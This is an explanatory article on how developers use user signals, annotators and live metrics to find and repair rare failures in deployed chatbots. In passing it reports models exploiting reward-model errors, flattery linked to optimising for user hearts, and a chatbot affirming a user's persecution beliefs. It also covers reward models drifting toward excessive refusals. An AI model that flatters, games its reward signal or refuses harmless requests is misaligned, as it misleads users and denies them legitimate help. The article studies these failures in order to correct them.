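# How human feedback and live metrics are used to find and fix rare failures in deployed language models

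## Why some failures appear only after release

Companies test each new version of a chatbot before they release it, but the public still finds faults that the tests missed. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's social chatbots sometimes replied in English to people who were chatting in Hindi. So after release, developers study users' reactions, pay people to rate responses, and compute statistics from live conversations, then train the next version on what they learn.

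Faults of this kind occur in corner cases, which are inputs or situations, rare or unforeseen in testing, where a deployed model fails. The term comes from engineering, where it means a special situation outside a system's normal operating parameters, according to *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on automated driving. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gave a more exact definition, which required an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location, but this has no obvious counterpart in a conversation. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) instead described corner cases as infrequent or critical, with few or no examples in datasets. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) likewise places them where training data are sparse.

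Definitions of a corner case that are based on data apply best to language models. Under these definitions, an input is a corner case if it is scarce in the data a developer used to train or test the model, even if it is common in the world. Messages in Hindi, for example, can be scarce in that data although Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers.

### What a test suite misses

A test suite is a fixed set of prompts that the developer writes or gathers before release, with a way to judge the responses. One of its limits is size. If a failure occurs in a share p of responses, the probability that n randomly drawn test prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, give an idea of realistic values for p. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023)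 reports that users flagged 2,272 of about 2.7 million chatbot messages as inappropriate, or roughly 1 in 1,200. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have contained none of them about 44% of the time. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, a sample of that size would miss it 99% of the time.

A bigger test suite helps only if its prompts resemble what users write. Developers often pay crowdworkers to produce conversations, and Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *BlenderBot 3* that the instructions given to these workers largely determine what the conversations are about. The conversations are therefore unlikely to match what real users want, which also changes over time. They were discussing training data, but the point applies equally to test prompts from the same source. Real users can also be less polite than the prompts in a test suite. Xu and colleagues classed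 about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users as adversarial, meaning that they tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Crowdworkers who reviewed the logs found 0.6% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. If Meta had tested only with polite prompts, it would have expected the 0.6% rate in all conversations.

Some failures appear only over several turns of a conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes several from conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to remove a few cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup. The problem became apparent only when the user ran the code and came back to complain that the data was gone.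 In another conversation, over eight consecutive turns, ChatGPT ended almost every message by asking whether the user would like it to continue, when it could have just taken the next step. Each question is harmless on its own, and a person grading the messages one at a time would pass all eight. A test that stops after one response cannot reveal either problem, whereas conversations with BlenderBot 3 ran to about 23 messages on average.

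Developers add tests for such failures once they know what to look for. A prompt in Hindi takes seconds to write, and a second language model can play the user in a long conversation. But it is hard to know beforehand which tests to write. Sheahan describes "unknown unknowns", which arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and the BlenderBot 3 report suggests that conversations with real people may be the best test of safety. The drawback is that users encounter the failures first, as the owner of the Excel file did when they lost data.

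### How developers make and update a chat model

A failure found in use can reach the next version by several routes, which correspond to the stages of building a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The larger versions of BlenderBot 3 started from a model pretrained on a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens; newer models use trillions. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it may continue a question with more questions because the developer has not yet trained it to behave as an assistant.

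Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in which each item pairs a conversation with a response worth imitating. For CharacterFlywheel, Meta's developers used high-scoring responses to messages from testers and users, safety examples, examples of tool use such as image generation, and general data from Llama 3.1, the Meta model they built on. They also added examples they had gathered for particular failures, so a corner case can directly enter the next model's training.

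Preference tuning shows a model what to avoid, which good examples alone do not. An annotator, a person hired and instructed to rate, compare or rewrite responses, picks the better of two responses to the same conversation. Training then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), works on such pairs without any intermediate model. Nie and colleagues use DPO with a small dataset to patch urgent safety and style problems.

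Annotators cannot judge every response a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model takes a conversation and a response and returns a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' recorded choices as well as possible.

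The reward model then guides reinforcement learning. The chat model generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty discourages large departures from an earlier version of the model. Developers can also use the reward model to pursue goals they could not otherwise train for. For example, a company may want users to return more often. Its developers cannot work out how to adjust billions of parameters from a count of returning users, but they can from reward scores. The score is only an estimate, and a model can learn to exploit its errors, so a signal that helps developers find failures can cause new ones when it becomes the training target.

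The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. In Meta's product, the description of the chatbot's character comes next, followed by the conversation so far. A developer can change a sentence in the system prompt and see the effect immediately, while every other repair needs a training run.

A chatbot can use a correction from a user for the rest of that conversation, but its parameters normally don't change until the developer releases a new version. Even BlenderBot 3, which its makers described as learning continually, was to learn in successive large batches.

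### The improvement loop

Each round follows roughly the same order: collect signals, find failures, measure them, trace the cause, build training data, retrain, check the result, release it, and watch again. The Excel failure illustrates these steps, though the repair described here is imaginary.

The user's complaint is a user signal, which is any user action that hints at the quality of a response, such as a thumbs-down, a request to regenerate the answer, or a correction. The developer collects these signals from production traffic, the real conversations that users have with the deployed model. Most complaints concern other problems, so the developer has a grader go through them. A grader is a language model instructed to decide whether a response shows a given failure, in this case code that destroys data without warning. The developer then establishes the failure rate, the share of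 responses or conversations with the failure, often stated per 100,000. Without this rate, the developer cannot decide whether the failure deserves attention or tell afterwards whether the fix worked. Next, the developer looks for the cause, which determines the right fix. The fine-tuning examples may contain hardly any clarifying questions, the reward model may score an immediate answer above a question, or the system prompt may include an instruction to be brief.

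If the examples are at fault, annotators write new ones in which the assistant asks what the user wants to delete or makes a copy first. The developer retrains the model on these to produce an unreleased candidate. The candidate has to handle ambiguous deletion requests better than the old model and pass a regression set, a fixed set of cases that the old model handled correctly. A model that has learned to ask before deleting may start asking before every action, which would bring back the nagging that Sheahan found in the other conversation. If the candidate passes, the developer runs an A/B test, giving it to a random share of users while the rest keep the current model. The developer then compares live metrics, such as the thumbs-down rate, which are computed continuously from production traffic. If the candidate does better, it replaces the current model, and its traffic supplies the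 signals for the next round.

### Origins of the method

Tesla provides an early example of this loop from the car industry. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reported that the company was using data from customers' cars to train its automated steering, and testing the results for later software updates. Rare scenes required a more selective method, which Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, described in a patent with a 2018 priority date, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025). Engineers train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand images of a difficult scene, such as a tunnel exit or a bicycle on the front rack of a bus, and send it to the cars by wireless update. The classifier uses an intermediate layer of the neural network already running in the car, so it needs little extra computing power. When its score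 for an image passes a threshold, the car can upload that image. People label the uploaded images, and engineers retrain the network and send it back to the fleet. Karpathy called this cycle a "data engine" (*Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot*, CleanTechnica, 2019). By Tesla's own accounts, it worked. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how the fleet returned tens of thousands of images to help the network recognize signs half hidden by foliage, and AIwire (2023) describes how adding 14,000 videos to the training data stopped the system from braking for parked cars.

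A chatbot can ask the user what went wrong. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built one that estimated from people's replies how satisfied they were. When the estimate fell too low, it apologised, asked what it should have said, and kept the answer for retraining. Adding material from its own conversations to 20,000 conventional training examples raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 conventional examples, the gain was only 1.6 points. The users in that experiment were paid crowdworkers. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, instead trained and deployed models in three rounds with more than 13,000 players of a free fantasy game, who took part for pleasure. Each utterance cost a fifth of the crowdsourcing price, and players became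 more willing to continue as the models improved. In 2022, BlenderBot 3 brought the approach to a public website, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a menu of reasons for disliking a message. Xu and colleagues (2023) trained its successor, BlenderBot 3x, on users' conversations and feedback. Its responses were rated good 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original.

Meta's CharacterFlywheel programme applied the loop to a commercial product, social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger whose characters users can create and share. Its developers went through 15 model versions, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after it. Nie and colleagues published their report in March 2026. The programme aimed mainly for engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use the chatbots, so its successes are better evidence about holding users' interest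 than about giving correct answers.

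## What users' reactions reveal about a failure

The owner of the Excel file came back to complain, which gave OpenAI a written account of what had gone wrong. Few users do this, so most of what a developer learns from production traffic comes from smaller reactions that are easy to collect but hard to interpret, such as a tap on an icon or a repeated question.

### Explicit and implicit signals

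Users of chat products can judge a response explicitly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, emoji reactions and written comments. Developers also infer judgements from implicit signals, which are things users do for other purposes. A user who regenerates an answer probably found the first one inadequate, and one who rephrases a question may have been misunderstood. Others correct the chatbot or leave in the middle of a task. Developers searching through logs can also look for conversations in which the user's tone becomes more negative.

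Implicit signals are plentiful, but the same action can have opposite meanings. A user who leaves may have found the answer or lost patience. Nie and colleagues recorded whether users of Meta's social chatbots sent another message within ten minutes and treated this as a sign of interest, although users may also write back to complain. The measure is reasonable for a chatbot that people use for company, but on a tax helpline a long conversation could mean that earlier answers were wrong.

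Search engines have learned from implicit signals for decades, mainly clicks on results. A chatbot usually gives one answer with nothing to click on, so *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) looks for substitutes in the user's mouse and eye movements. Such substitutes are useful partly because, according to earlier research the paper cites, people become less satisfied when a product asks them for ratings too often.

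### How few failures receive a rating

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how users rate messages from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one.

Sparse ratings are a particular problem for rare failures, because the number of rated cases depends on the failure rate multiplied by the rating rate. Suppose that a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and that users rate 1% of the conversations where it occurs. A million conversations then contain 100 failures, of which users rate one. If users give a thumbs-down for any reason in 0.5% of all conversations, that one case is among about 5,000 thumbs-downs. The difficulty also depends on the size of the service. At these assumed rates, a developer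 with 100 million conversations a day would collect 100 rated cases daily, and the main difficulty would be finding them among half a million thumbs-downs. A developer with 50,000 conversations a day would wait an average of 20 days for a single rated case.

The number of complaints also doesn't give the failure rate. The crowdworkers' review of BlenderBot 3's logs implies that users flagged at most about one in seven of its inappropriate messages, even if every flag was justified.

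### Ratings and return visits

To test whether ratings reflect more than a passing mood, Han and colleagues at Meta compared people's ratings on their first day with whether they were still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days later. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the rate of hearts, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same rise in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same rise in thumbs-down. All three results were statistically significant, and the analysis controlled for how many messages people sent on the first day and how often they asked for images.

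Odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning, so the changes in probability are smaller than they sound. If 40% of users normally return, the odds are 0.67. Raising the odds by 8% brings the probability to about 42%, and lowering them by 7% brings it to about 38%. Only 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a ten-point rise in that share would occur only in unusual users who tap hearts often, and no new version of the model could produce it across all users. The link may also not be causal, because people who already like the product may be more likely both to tap hearts and to come back.

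Hearts also reveal little about factual errors, so they are unlikely to show that the assistant gave a wrong date in a warm tone. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. When Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

### Biases in ratings

Nie and colleagues identified four biases when they trained models to predict users' reactions to Meta's social chatbots. One comes from delay, because users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and then give it to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these ratings therefore favours long answers over questions. A question would have helped the Excel user more, but few people would have given it a thumbs-up.

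Ratings are also biased because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta AI, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The bias is harmless while developers only read the ratings, but it caused problems when Meta trained a model to earn Love reactions. Nie and colleagues connect it with the flattery for which OpenAI's GPT-4o became known.

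The share of positive ratings also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings were positive in role-play and 60% in image generation, a model could predict ratings better than chance by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning anything about quality. The difference can also mislead people who look only at the totals, because the product's overall approval would fall if more users started asking for images, even if no response had become worse. Developers can avoid this mistake by comparing ratings within each use.

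Finally, a rating may reflect earlier parts of the conversation. Nie and colleagues found that their models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in previous turns, and too little on the latest response. If a chatbot has been helpful for ten minutes and then makes a mistake, the user may still give it a thumbs-up. Han and colleagues also note that a rating after several turns could concern the last response, a previous one or even the user's own prompts.

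Users' ratings also lack the comparison that annotators usually make between two responses to the same conversation. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of such comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to the annotator's choice. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs, so losing the comparison does little damage in itself. But the labels still came from annotators who had carefully judged a particular response, so the experiment leaves out the four biases above.

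### Feedback in users' replies

Many people who never rate a response react to it in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these replies into five types. In the hypothetical examples below, a user has asked when a museum opens on Sunday and the chatbot has given Saturday's hours. The last column shows how many replies of each type the researchers found in real conversations.

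| Type of reply | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "What time does the museum open on Sunday?" | 37 |
| Points out the error and corrects it | "No, those are Saturday's hours. I need Sunday's." | 18 |
| Points out the error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure that's for Sunday?" | 24 |
| Approves of the response | "Thank you!" (after a correct answer) | 9 |

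The 101 replies came from 77 of 223 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. Approval is rare, perhaps because users can get a better answer by complaining but gain nothing by thanking the model. Replies that include a correction are the most useful to developers because they describe the answer the user wanted. Repeated requests are easy to overlook because they mention no fault and are recognizable only by comparison with the user's previous message.

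Estimates of how often people give such feedback vary widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, including 34 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In the WildChat conversations, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 users' second messages and in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a grader classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection. The grader labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

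The most likely explanation is that the studies define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a chart as negative feedback, because the chart should already have had a label. Peng and colleagues looked for explicit judgements in their first count, but when they later built a training set, they treated relevant follow-up questions as a sign of approval, because an engaged user is probably a satisfied one. The two studies could therefore classify the same question in opposite ways. A developer who tracks complaints has to use the same definition throughout, or the complaint count will change even when the model has not.

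Even with a fixed definition of feedback, automatic detection misses much of it. Two researchers on Liu's team independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then gave the full conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. When asked for the exact type of feedback, it was right 49% of the time.

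GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models are likely to do better. But some dissatisfaction may not be visible in the text. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The researchers tested whether a program could detect these responses from the user's next message. Of the messages tested, 17.8% followed a response marked as dissatisfying. The researchers scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of correct alarms across all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1, given only the user's message, scored 26%.

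A small model scored 32% when it saw only the chatbot's response and not the user's reply, so the reply added almost nothing for that model. The examples suggest that this is because a reply can be an unclear sign of whether the user was satisfied. One dissatisfied user replied only "SHORTER" after receiving a biography for a shop's Instagram page. Another asked for ten more uses for a brick, was dissatisfied with the list, and asked for "5 more". A Japanese user told the chatbot that it had the wrong television programme but did not mark the response as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues also found that comparing a message with the user's previous one helped in English but made little difference in Polish and Japanese. They had only 20 Polish and 26 Japanese conversations, too few to separate the effect of language from chance. Still, a developer who tunes a complaint detector on English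 could easily miss failures such as the English replies to Hindi speakers.

### Misplaced complaints and misplaced praise

Some user reactions are clear but misleading. For example, a user may complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a developer who takes the complaint at face value will record the refusal as a failure.

Peng and colleagues measured what such complaints do to a reward model. Their grader sorted replies from WildChat into five levels of satisfaction. After they dropped the neutral level, about 186,000 examples remained, with labels from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the probability that the user's satisfaction y exceeds each of the first three levels. The score is

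R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the response scores 2.7.

In a second pass, the grader looked for complaints about justified refusals, and the researchers corrected about 572 labels in this way, or 0.3% of the data. On test prompts that called for a refusal, the smaller version of WildReward preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections also made the model favor refusals somewhat too much, which Peng and colleagues pass over. On harmless prompts, it correctly preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time with the corrections, compared with 97.0% without them.

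Han and colleagues had the same problem with Love reactions, since users rarely give one when the assistant refuses a request. Removing the affected examples with a simple safety classifier helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate reward model for safety to counteract this bias.

Users also praise responses that the chatbot should not have given. Liu and colleagues scored samples of 1,000 user messages from both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat for toxicity. Prompts whose responses had earned praise were slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. The researchers read the conversations and found users thanking the chatbot for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some praised it to encourage it to go further. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses, and were no more common among the responses that drew complaints than among the others. Complaints about refusals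 are therefore a small share of all complaints, though WildReward shows that a small share is enough to distort a reward model.

In other cases the user does not recognise the harm at the time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude agreed that a user was being persecuted. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

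Some people who sent such messages later regretted it, making remarks like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given during the conversation cannot reflect that regret, so a developer who looks for failures only among the thumbs-downs will miss many of these cases and may count them as successes.

### The dispute over replies as training data

Researchers disagree about whether users' complaints can improve the next model. From each collection, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests whose responses had drawn complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each request twice, once given only the request and once also given the original response and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the two new answers. For requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the answer written with the complaint won only 48% of the time even when the reward model also had the complaint, and 19% when it had only the original request.

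They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind from each collection, which gave four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-part questions, models trained on answers written with the complaint did better in three comparisons and showed no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, they did worse in all four. Mistral-7B, trained on answers to WildChat requests, scored 51.7 there when the answers were written without the complaints and 31.8 when they were written with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

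Choosing requests that had drawn complaints instead of random ones did not help on WildBench either. However, the test used 500 varied questions and could easily have missed the repair of a few particular faults, so the result does not rule out improving a model by collecting its failures.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints are useful, but that the usual way of judging the results hides this. They first removed complaints that reflect one person's taste. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan, the first answer was not at fault. A grader kept 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to anyone who might ask the same question. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter, which may explain part of the earlier disappointing results.

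Two models then revised the criticised responses in 1,000 real cases, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The larger one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the issue in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed it in 26% without the complaint and 53% with it. The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the issue, and had a grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better of the two revisions or declare a tie. It chose the revision that fixed the issue in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Ties counted as wrong choices.

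Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with known errors, which they planted in sound answers to 500 difficult questions. Some left out a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive accounts. When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the grader chose the sound one at least 96% of the time. When it compared two full revisions by the larger model, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose correctly in just 54.6% of cases. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes of tone and layout, and the grader appears to have favoured those changes over the correction.

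Graders also had more trouble with errors that they could not repair themselves. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as grader, chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the planted error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the complaint to fix it. This is a problem for developers who rely on graders to find failures, because a model may miss the same errors when grading as when writing, and these are the cases where a user's complaint is most valuable.

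The results on the planted errors also suggest that a thumbs-down helps about a third as much as a written correction. When told only that something was wrong, the larger model fixed 3.4 percentage points more errors than it did without feedback, and the smaller one fixed 10.3 points more. When the feedback explained how to fix the error, the gains were 9.3 and 31.6 points.

The evidence from real complaints is weaker than the percentages suggest. A grader decided whether each revision had fixed the issue, and human annotators checked a sample of its decisions. Their agreement with the grader was high for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but not far above chance for real complaints (0.24). This casts doubt on the rises from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, and also on the 34% and 54%, because the same decisions determined which revision counted as correct. The grader also checked whether a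 revision had addressed the complaint, which gives an advantage to a model that has read it. The results for planted errors don't have the agreement problem, but a language model that knew the error wrote the feedback, and real users are seldom so precise.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the complaints, so their results do not directly contradict the WildBench scores. Peng and colleagues provide better evidence that replies can help in training. They used replies to build a reward model, WildReward, rather than to rewrite individual answers. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with WildReward's scores, its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model built from annotators' comparisons. Their reward models also improved when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users,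 perhaps because individual users' quirks matter less.

People could in principle judge whether a revision made using a user's complaint is better than one made without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this on a small scale and found it extremely difficult, because the responses were long, the differences were often in small details, and judging them required expertise in many fields.

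## Ratings by annotators and experts

Meta trained its social chatbots mainly on the judgements of paid annotators, although users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect. Nie and colleagues explain that the reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas with annotators they could control which responses people judged and by what standard. A developer can ask annotators a specific question, such as whether the chatbot refused a harmless request, while a thumbs-down shows only that someone disliked something. Annotators can also judge any conversation, including the great majority that users never rate.

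Annotators can also see faults that users cannot. An annotator who reads many conversations can notice that a chatbot uses the same phrase in all of them, while a user who has had only one conversation cannot. Annotators can check facts that a user took on trust. But an ordinary annotator, like the user, may not recognise a reply that encourages a delusion, so some developers also hire clinicians.

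### How annotators work

Before annotation, Meta's developers remove conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, then drop messages that closely resemble others, so that annotators do not spend their time on hundreds of similar greetings. They also limit each character to 3% of the sample and take at least 10% of the sample from the first turn of a conversation. Dropping near-duplicates tends to raise the share of unusual requests, which helps find corner cases, but the share of bad responses in the sample may then differ from the failure rate in production traffic.

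In static annotation, annotators read a finished conversation and judge the last response, which lets them cover what users really write. In live chat, they talk to the chatbot themselves and judge each response as it arrives, so they can pursue a fault they suspect. Meta also ran separate live chats in which annotators mildly challenged the chatbot to see whether it would abandon its assigned character.

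In both settings, annotators answer questions about a response, choose the more engaging of two responses, or rewrite a poor one. Developers use the answers to see which failures occur, the choices to train the reward model, and the rewrites as examples of what the chatbot should have written. The second response in each pair comes from another model or from a model prompted to improve on the first. The developers discard pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, because the reward model could otherwise learn to prefer long or cheerful responses regardless of content.

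Choosing between two responses also avoids the problem that people use numerical scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items and others to 81%. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

Meta added questions for annotators when its chatbots gained new abilities, such as image generation, and when developers noticed a failure that needed fixing. The developers also revised the annotators' guidelines after one version used far too many emojis. Two questions stayed throughout because they covered the most frequent failures, which were false refusals, where the chatbot declined a request it should have answered, and templated responses, which repeat a pattern or phrase found in many others. A developer who wanted to catch the Excel failure could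 add a question about whether the code deletes anything the user did not clearly ask to delete. But there would be no earlier answers to compare with, so the developer could not tell whether the failure had become more common unless annotators reviewed old conversations.

Nie and colleagues credit annotators with making the chatbots better at staying in character. Annotators marked responses that broke the character's instructions and rewrote them when both alternatives failed. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of responses that broke the instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in mildly challenging chats. On a broader set of test conversations, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions, so some of the improvement may have been limited to the kind of chat annotators had worked on.

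### Disagreement between annotators

People often disagree about which response is more engaging, so a developer must decide whether to pay several annotators to judge each pair or to collect single judgements on more pairs. To compare the options, Nie and colleagues had three annotators independently judge pairs of responses from user traffic. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three agreed, all the judgements including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen judgement per pair. They tested every model against both single and unanimous judgements. The table shows how often a reward model that scores each response separately picked the preferred one.

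| Training data | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy on unanimous judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

All three kinds of training raised accuracy on unanimous judgements by about four points, but accuracy on single judgements barely rose. A second type of reward model, which reads both responses together, gave a similar result. Its accuracy rose from 67.1% to between 72.1% and 72.9% on unanimous judgements, and from 59.1% to between 60.6% and 61.5% on single ones.

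Unanimous labels matter more for testing than for training. Random errors in training labels partly cancel out over many examples, but errors in test labels limit even a perfect model's score. When annotators split two to one, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will disagree with a randomly chosen annotator a third of the time. A developer with a fixed budget would probably do best to buy one judgement per pair for training and save repeated judgements for a smaller test set.

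Nie and colleagues warn that this result concerns engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Rare failures may also need more care, because most annotators can miss them. If two of three annotators overlook that a macro deletes whole rows, the dissenting vote is the useful one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) preserves such votes by training the reward model on the share of annotators who chose each response instead of on the majority's choice.

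Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The researchers therefore tested only on the strong preferences, which fits Meta's finding that test labels need to be cleaner than training labels.

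Annotators can settle some disagreements through discussion. Those who ranked research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing the cases they disagreed on. The researchers discarded the cases that remained in dispute. This makes the test cleaner, but discussion takes time, and some annotators may defer to more confident colleagues.

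The choice of annotators also matters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of responses. The two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs. Even when both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet the six models in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever group judged them, because most of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Crowdworkers may therefore be good enough to tell which of two clearly different models is better. A developer collecting individual failures to repair cannot average out these differences, and would get a different list from experts than from crowdworkers.

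### How comparisons age

Comparisons also become less useful as the chatbot changes. In autumn 2024, Nie and colleagues collected four batches of comparisons, roughly a month apart, and trained a new version of the reward model after each one. They then tested every version on all four batches.

The September version picked the preferred response in 72.5% of September's static comparisons but in only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would score 50%. On live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Later versions also did poorly on new batches before training on them, scoring roughly 55–60% on static comparisons and 50–55% on live ones. Once the developers added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose to 72–74% for static comparisons and 63–67% for live ones. Accuracy on earlier batches stayed about the same or improved slightly.

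The decline was sudden. The September version did no worse on December's static comparisons (57.5%) than on October's, so the age of the data itself was probably not the cause. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch has its own patterns of preference. New versions of the chatbot write different responses, and users make different requests. Changes in the team of annotators could have a similar effect. The developers kept the guidelines for comparing responses nearly constant, which they believe is why newer batches did not contradict older ones.

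A company therefore cannot buy one large set of comparisons and keep using it. A reward model is likely to be least reliable on the newest chatbot's responses, which it has to score in the next round of training. In the live-chat results, an outdated reward model did little better than chance.

### Clinicians' ratings of sensitive conversations

The largest published example of expert rating concerns ChatGPT users in mental distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped the company improve its default model, GPT-5. Some wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from, and others rated the safety of responses from different models or advised on the general approach.

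OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define the conversations in question and describe good and bad responses to them. Outside experts reviewed these definitions. The guide to severe mental health symptoms covers signs of psychosis and mania, as well as milder signals such as isolated delusions. Another covers suicide and self-harm, and a third covers emotional reliance, in which a user shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the desired response, the chatbot takes the user's fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do this.

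The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are and how much the model's responses improved.

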